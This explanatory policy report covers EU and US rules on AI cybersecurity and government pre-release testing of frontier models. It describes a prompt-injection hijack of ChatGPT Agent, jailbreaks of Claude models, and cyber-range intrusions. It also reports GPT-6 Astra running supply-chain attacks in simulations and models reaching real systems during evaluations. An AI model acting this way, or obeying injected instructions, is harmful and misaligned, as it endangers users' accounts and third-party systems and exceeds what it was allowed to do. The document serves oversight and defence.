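The Commission estimated that compliance would cost companies and public authorities up to about €29 billion in total, and that safer products would save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year in security incident costs. Even at the low end, one year's savings would be about six times the total cost of compliance. The savings estimate is much less certain than the cost estimate because it depends on how many attacks better products would prevent, which nobody can check until the main duties have applied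 for some time. Both estimates date from 2022, before AI models could find and exploit flaws without help.

A product can fall under both the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and its AI Act. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act and the maker's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection demanded by Article 15 of the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the maker must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. It also thinks the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to a term that the AI Act left open.

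The maker of a product covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both, to avoid duplication. That procedure is often self-assessment, so some important products could have avoided the outside check that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. An exception therefore keeps the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure for the cybersecurity of important and critical products.

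In January 2026 the Commission proposed further changes to EU cybersecurity law that would give ENISA a larger role and normally allow 12 months to write a certification scheme. Faster schemes could matter for AI, because a test that takes several years to agree on may be out of date before anyone uses it. Certification would remain voluntary unless another law required it.

### Why the high-risk duties are late

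None of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply in the areas listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the requirements will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned.

The amendment's stated reasons are that technical standards and other guidance were late, and that governments were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act depends on. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on each of the main requirements, and expected them by April 2025. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is meant to give makers a detailed way to meet Article 15. ETSI's finished standard, EN 304 223, can't replace it because following it gives no presumption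 of compliance with the AI Act.

The lack of standards was a real problem for makers of biometric systems, who must use a notified body when there is no standard to follow, because few such bodies were ready. It is a weaker excuse for makers of other Annex III systems. The CV tool's maker can assess its own product with or without a standard, and the requirements in Articles 9 and 15 have been public since 2024. It could have complied, though at a higher cost and with the risk that a regulator would later disagree with its choices.

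Politics also contributed to the delay. The amendment refers repeatedly to the burden on companies, and it simplifies several duties unrelated to standards. The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start once it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The European Parliament voted on its own changes, set out in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. The final law uses fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if prEN 18282 is still a draft. Unfinished standards seem to have been a substantial cause of the delay but not a sufficient one, and the cybersecurity standard was only one of several that were late.

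The delay will affect products beyond the new deadlines, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model as well as those already sold. A company could launch its CV tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without assessing it. The exemption could also discourage a company from redesigning an insecure system, because a significant change would make all the duties apply at once. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2, 2030.

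The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. The rules for general-purpose models still apply, as do the GDPR and the duty to report exploited flaws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026.

The amendment also banned, from December 2, 2026, the sale of AI systems that can readily produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the maker has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The measures must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't require significant technical changes to the system. An image generator may now be illegal to sell if a simple, well-known trick defeats its filter. For this one kind of harm, EU law already requires safeguards to resist attack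 before a system can be sold, even without a harmonised standard.

### Three American state laws

The state laws target companies that build frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do not cover the company that makes the CV tool or the hospital that installs an assistant.

| Law | Applies from | Disclosure | Outside audit | Government approval before release |
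|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 | No |

California comes closest to requiring a review before release. Before or when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including serious cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully report that none did. Its safety framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Companies had disclosed little about weight security under their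 voluntary commitments, so this duty addresses a gap for the companies large enough to be covered.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The final law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

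Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside check. The law firm Morrison Foerster described SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors could discover that a company has ignored its own safety framework, which the public cannot learn from reading the published version. But the audits are annual and developers release new models several times a year, so a model could be on sale and widely used for months before an auditor examined how the company had tested it.

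### Cost, small firms and missing standards

The main argument for binding duties is that the market does not reward security enough. Buyers can't easily see whether a product is secure, and the harm from an insecure one often falls on other people. *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* describes this market failure in connected devices, which makers sold with widespread flaws and often never patched. AI products have the same problem. A job applicant who loses a place to someone who hid text in a CV to fool an AI screening tool did not choose the tool and will probably never learn what happened.

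Companies object to the cost. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. But a study for the Commission found that a company without a quality management system might have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up. A large firm can spread this cost over many products, but for a start-up with one product it could exceed the value of the first sale.

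In response, the amendment lets more firms use simplified procedures. The original Act already let small and medium-sized companies submit shorter technical documentation on a standard form, which notified bodies have to accept. The amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. It also lets most small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. The amendment requires the level of protection to stay the same. Simplifying paperwork for smaller firms is reasonable, but simplifying testing for them would be a mistake. A five-person company can sell a CV tool to thousands of employers, and an applicant's hidden text works just as well against its product as against a large supplier's.

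The objection about standards is harder to answer. If the law applies before a standard exists, companies have to guess what "appropriate" security means, and cautious ones may overspend while careless ones do very little. A standard written too early could be worse, because it might give legal protection to products that pass a poor test. For example, if prEN 18282 accepted a test against a fixed set of known attacks as proof of resistance, a product could pass and be presumed to comply with the law even if it failed against attackers who adapted to it.

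Standards writers could avoid much of this problem by starting with what a system can do. Testers can already check whether an AI tool can open records it doesn't need, send messages without a person's approval, or act on a stranger's text with the owner's privileges. Small companies can afford these checks, which don't become outdated with each new attack. A later edition of the standard could set the required level of attack resistance, once there is better evidence about how to measure it.

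## Government tests of AI models before release, 2023 to 2026

European law leaves the testing of frontier models mainly to their developers, who report the results to officials. Starting in 2023, the British and American governments set up institutes whose own staff test the models. The institutes get access through voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse it, and neither institute can forbid a release.

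### From company promises to government testers

On July 21, 2023, seven American companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly through independent experts. The tests would cover cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights and to share information about risks with governments. Nine more companies made similar promises over the following year. Each company could choose its own testers and faced no penalty for breaking its promises.

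President Biden added a legal duty on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, which required companies only to notify the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, had to report on the training, its protection of the weights, and its red teaming results, including the model's ability to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. No publicly known model had passed the threshold when Biden signed the order.

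In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter. Companies would have reported any training runs above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, with 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty before anyone could judge whether it worked. The White House addressed the subject again in 2026 with Executive Order 14409.

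Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the American one inside NIST. Both institutes outlasted Biden's executive order on AI. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years.

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements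 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In autumn 2024, the two institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using publicly known techniques, the testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, as researchers had with other companies' models. OpenAI's o1 followed in December. It solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best of the other models in the comparison solved 14. The institutes published both reports after the models were on sale, about four weeks later for Claude and two weeks later for o1. Neither test is known to have changed a release.

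A 2025 test had a clearer effect. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, by combining ordinary software flaws with hidden instructions to the model. The attack, which worked about half the time, let an outsider control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the first customers had already used the vulnerable version. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

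### How a cyber evaluation works

The quickest method is to ask the model questions, such as which command lists the open connections on a server. Testers can mark the answers in minutes, but a model may know the right command and still be unable to break into a system. AISI began with chat-based tests in 2023 and moved to practical tasks as the models improved.

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short secret text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. For example, the flag might be in the database of a website that is open to SQL injection. The model gets the system's address and an instruction to find the flag. It writes a command, a supporting program runs the command on a test computer and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. The run ends when the model submits the flag or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.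 A program can check the flag, so nobody has to judge how good an answer is.

AISI sorts these tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and averages several runs for each model. At the two harder levels, a model may use up to 50 million tokens per run, twenty times the limit at the easier levels. Models often do better when they can work for longer, so a low score may mean only that the testers stopped the run too soon.

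Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine many skills, as a real attacker must, testers use a cyber range, which is a simulated network of computers. In AISI's range The Last Ones, an attack on a company takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Testers record how many steps each model completes, so they can compare models even when none of them finishes.

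Other tests use real products. In FrontierCyber, a test from the private security company Irregular, a model looks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and measures whether the model can build a complete working attack. CAISI and AISI used ExploitBench in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

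Testers often use a version of the model with its safeguards removed, because refusals would make a capable model look incapable. The score then measures what someone could do after stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards. To find out how much help an ordinary user could get, testers separately try to jailbreak the normal product, which means tricking it into giving forbidden help. An institute needs both results because weak safeguards matter little on a model that can't hack.

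All these methods test a model's offensive capabilities. Prompt injection tests, such as CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent, assess robustness. Government cyber evaluations have no standard test for privacy, though the ChatGPT Agent attack would have exposed the user's accounts.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected partners because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. It also began Project Glasswing, an effort of more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, but published its results after the announcement. Anthropic appears to have based its decision to limit the release on its own evidence.

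AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The table gives AISI's published range results for 2026, except those for GPT-5.5.

| Range | Model | Month of report | Complete attacks |
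|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
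| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to measure a modest improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) quotes AISI as saying that no model had completed that range before. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also given the newer version to its partners, so this test covered a model that outsiders were using.

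The Last Ones had no defenders and did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

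Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separately administered parts, for office, management and research, and it encrypts or signs internal traffic. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

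Each model started on a computer with a connection to the network but no login details. Its goal was to take control of the research section's Windows computers by recovering the hash of the administrator's password, a scrambled form that an intruder can often use in place of the password itself. It received no further guidance. The two Astra models studied the network's protocols, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

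*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of its ability on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably higher than 78%. It is less certain how far the result applies to other networks.

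A setup error made the first stage easier than AISI intended. The range's router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The result is therefore good evidence about attackers who already have a foothold in the network, but weaker evidence about those who start from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, presumably with the same router, so the error alone did not make the range easy.

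The defences also had gaps. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A security team might have noticed the intruder during a 15-hour attack and cut them off. AISI had switched off one Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked poorly in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most companies use. But AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

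### The developers' own assessments

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking before AISI published its range results. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Before the launch, OpenAI said that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule the level out.

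That assessment affected the release more than any government test is known to have done. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release on September 3, 2026, after the model triggered the company's safety rules (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). The company tested its safeguards more heavily and strengthened them. OpenAI said it would first offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers, then let more people use them for defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The delay and the limits on access are better evidence of a working review than a published score, because they disadvantaged OpenAI.

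Outside results mostly support the rating. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the share of FrontierCyber challenges the model solved was well above GPT-5.6 Sol's:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On a separate set of attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. But GPT-6 Astra solved more of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels don't match how hard the challenges are for the model. It also scored zero at the top level, which shows that some real targets were still beyond it in September.

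Zero Energy closely matches the second route to "Critical" because each model received one goal and had to devise its own attack on a well-protected network. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating for both models. The first route requires success against many real systems, which a test on one simulated network can't show. Irregular's test comes closer to meeting that requirement because it uses real products.

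Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, but by the end of April AISI had found that GPT-5.5 was about as capable. On AISI's hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% earlier in the month, so those two scores probably cover different tasks or runs, and the three-point gap between the models means little. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics used this similarity to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated.

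GPT-5.5's scores support the sceptics' doubts about how unusual Claude Mythos was, but they don't show that either model was harmless. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thought hacking ability was increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, a developer could produce a dangerous model without intending to, which strengthens the case for testing every frontier model, including those that developers don't market as good at security.

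System cards cover more than the institutes' cyber reports. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes separate tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection and the model's tendency to break restrictions, along with AISI's findings on the model's conduct and how easily people can monitor it. In 29.2% of one set of AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain, for instance by creating fake identities and adding malicious code to imitation open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A customer who read only the range results would not learn about these attacks.

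### Four days in November

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday with its own "Critical" rating, and AISI published its report two weeks later. OpenAI could have seen early results, but nothing public suggests that the results changed the release. The cyber range results for GPT-6 Astra came out 89 days after that model went on sale.

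Short access periods are a growing problem because models now work on a single task for so long. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours takes up almost half of a four-day test. Testers can start many runs at once, but if they find a mistake in the range, such as the router setting, they may not have time to fix it and start again. More time would also let them try different supporting software, which AISI expects would improve the results.

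A longer private test of the same model gave OpenAI time to fix a weakness before release and gave the tester time to check the fix. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It had found that when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around the model, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and SecureBio finished its report on November 13. The versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the change restored a second layer of protection.

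Government testers have advantages over private ones. AISI has run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it can compare a new model with older ones and with competitors' models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and it can test in classified settings and consult experts from across the government. Those experts may know attack methods that no company could put in a public benchmark.

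The institutes can also warn people who have no say in a release. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). A hospital, for instance, can install updates sooner and remove old accounts. The warning would have been more useful before November 17, while customers still had no access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

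The government institutes depend on the companies they test. Selbst feared that private assessors would be lenient with developers to win more work. Government staff don't need the fees, but a developer that disliked a report could give them less access to its next model or less time to test it. The agreements also let officials learn much more than the public does. CAISI has published only some of its more than 40 evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how often it found a serious problem or what the developer did next. Full publication would expose trade secrets and working attacks, but a short notice for each released model could give the dates of the test, the access the testers had and whether the developer changed anything without revealing either.

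Funding also limits what the institutes can do. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one. A hard cyber range takes months of specialist work to build, and two models beat the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. The tests also need their own secure facilities, since models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026 (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

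AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models. CAISI has announced access agreements only with American companies. Officials can test a foreign open-weight model after its developer publishes the weights, but by then nobody can withdraw it. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and its later measurements showed a smaller gap. Those measurements ended in February 2026, before the jump with Mythos Preview. If the gap has stayed about the same, limiting the release of a dangerous model gives defenders less than a year to prepare for similar abilities in a model that anyone can download.

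## The United States review of models with advanced hacking ability, June to December 2026

In June 2026, the American government showed that it could keep a frontier model off the market, which CAISI and AISI have no power to do. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking ability. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and on June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events are the fullest trial of pre-release government review so far, although officials have kept most of the rules secret.

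### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, 60 days to create a test and a procedure.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity. The order doesn't publicly define the category, so a developer can't tell from the text whether its model is covered.

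The procedure is voluntary, and the agencies had to design it with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An electricity company, for instance, could use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar tool.

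The 30 days end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days instead of 30. The order doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is concern about delaying releases. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Thirty days is still much longer than the four days AISI spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

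Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies all their powers under other laws. Section 5 also says that the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue the government for violating the clause.

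In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review period was too short to find the risks. Developers might also hesitate to take part because officials may ask probing questions about a model's design, training data and red teaming results.

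### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the 5.1 versions that followed in September, the two products shared an underlying model, and Fable was the version for the general public.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, describes its contents. Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on export control laws and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company switched off both models for everyone that night,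 presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had acted because officials had learned of a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Researchers at Amazon had found the method, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem possible today, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

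Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence to compare with the company's account. Still, Anthropic's argument about the standard had merit. Programmers and criminals both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so no safeguard can block every harmful request without also blocking some useful ones.

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, American officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. The review did not stop the release, but the ban came three days later. A developer that cooperates with government testers therefore can't assume that the government will accept the result.

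In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the official explanation, which cites an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is the export control term for a product reaching people who should not have it.

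It is unclear whether the government changed its mind because of better safeguards, Anthropic's promises or a second look at the evidence. Anthropic updated the safeguards and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Such a standard would have been useful on June 12, when the government treated something Anthropic considered trivial as a threat to national security.

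### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On June 26 it released the models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said that this process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026).

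On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. None of these statements mentions a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass or a result that would have kept it in preview. The framework did not exist yet, so OpenAI was waiting for a decision that had no written procedure.

A 12-day delay is short compared with Meta's wait of almost a year to train on Europeans' posts. The delay also gave the partners time to look for flaws in their own systems before everyone else had the model. But large organisations often take more than 12 days to install an update after someone finds a flaw, so the benefit may have been modest.

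### A framework only participants can read

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with AI companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and would give details only to companies involved in the process. The order requires a classified benchmark, but it does not require the framework to be either kept secret or published. Semafor pointed out that companies that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

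The briefing also covered open-weight models, but Axios's sources didn't say what the government had decided about them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would exempt such models. The exemption would matter only once an open-weight model could hack well enough to cross the threshold, and review before release would then be especially valuable because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The exemption therefore makes more sense as industrial policy than as a response to open-weight models being less capable than the best American ones. American developers of open-weight models compete with Chinese developers, who are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test.

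Critics also say that the administration pressed companies to join. Meta's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a company joined willingly or under pressure. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but in August it was among the companies awaiting a briefing on the American framework, and in September it signed a safety accord at the White House. It may have found the American terms easier to accept, or wanted to avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received.

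Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the same accord on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks on frontier models. A company should monitor its models for risks such as hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it gives the government no new role in approving releases.

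### The lawsuit for disclosure

Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against the abuse of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued the White House cyber office and three other parts of the government on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but wants to know how the government decides which ones companies can release.

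Later in September the group narrowed its request to four subjects. They were the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the process, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list:

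| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Confidential advice, including legal advice |
| 28 messages that tell AI companies which partners the government has cleared | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

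The first message about cleared partners on the list is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving early users before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. This suggests that selection starts with a developer's existing customers, so a hospital or water company that doesn't already buy from a leading developer may never be considered.

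When asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed only to the draft order from May, which it won't release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these reasons as of November 6.

In December, outsiders still know about the process mainly from the order, the government's list and news reports. Even for GPT-6.2 Astra, the government has not said publicly whether the NSA designated it a covered frontier model, how long officials had access to it or what they found.

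### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

The administration presents the review as cooperation with an industry that it doesn't want to regulate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach at the signing of the September accord. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

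Critics on the left and right consider the review a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argues that the order "was really establishing" an involuntary licensing system from the beginning. The left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the review an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks reported by PYMNTS.

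A licensing system requires developers to get approval and penalizes those who don't. The order does neither, so a developer can ignore the framework and release its model without punishment.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence to serve foreign customers and threatened prosecution. Anthropic could comply quickly only by withdrawing the models from Americans too. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. This doesn't strictly contradict Trump's order, because the Commerce Department used a different law and could have sent the same letter if he had never signed the order.

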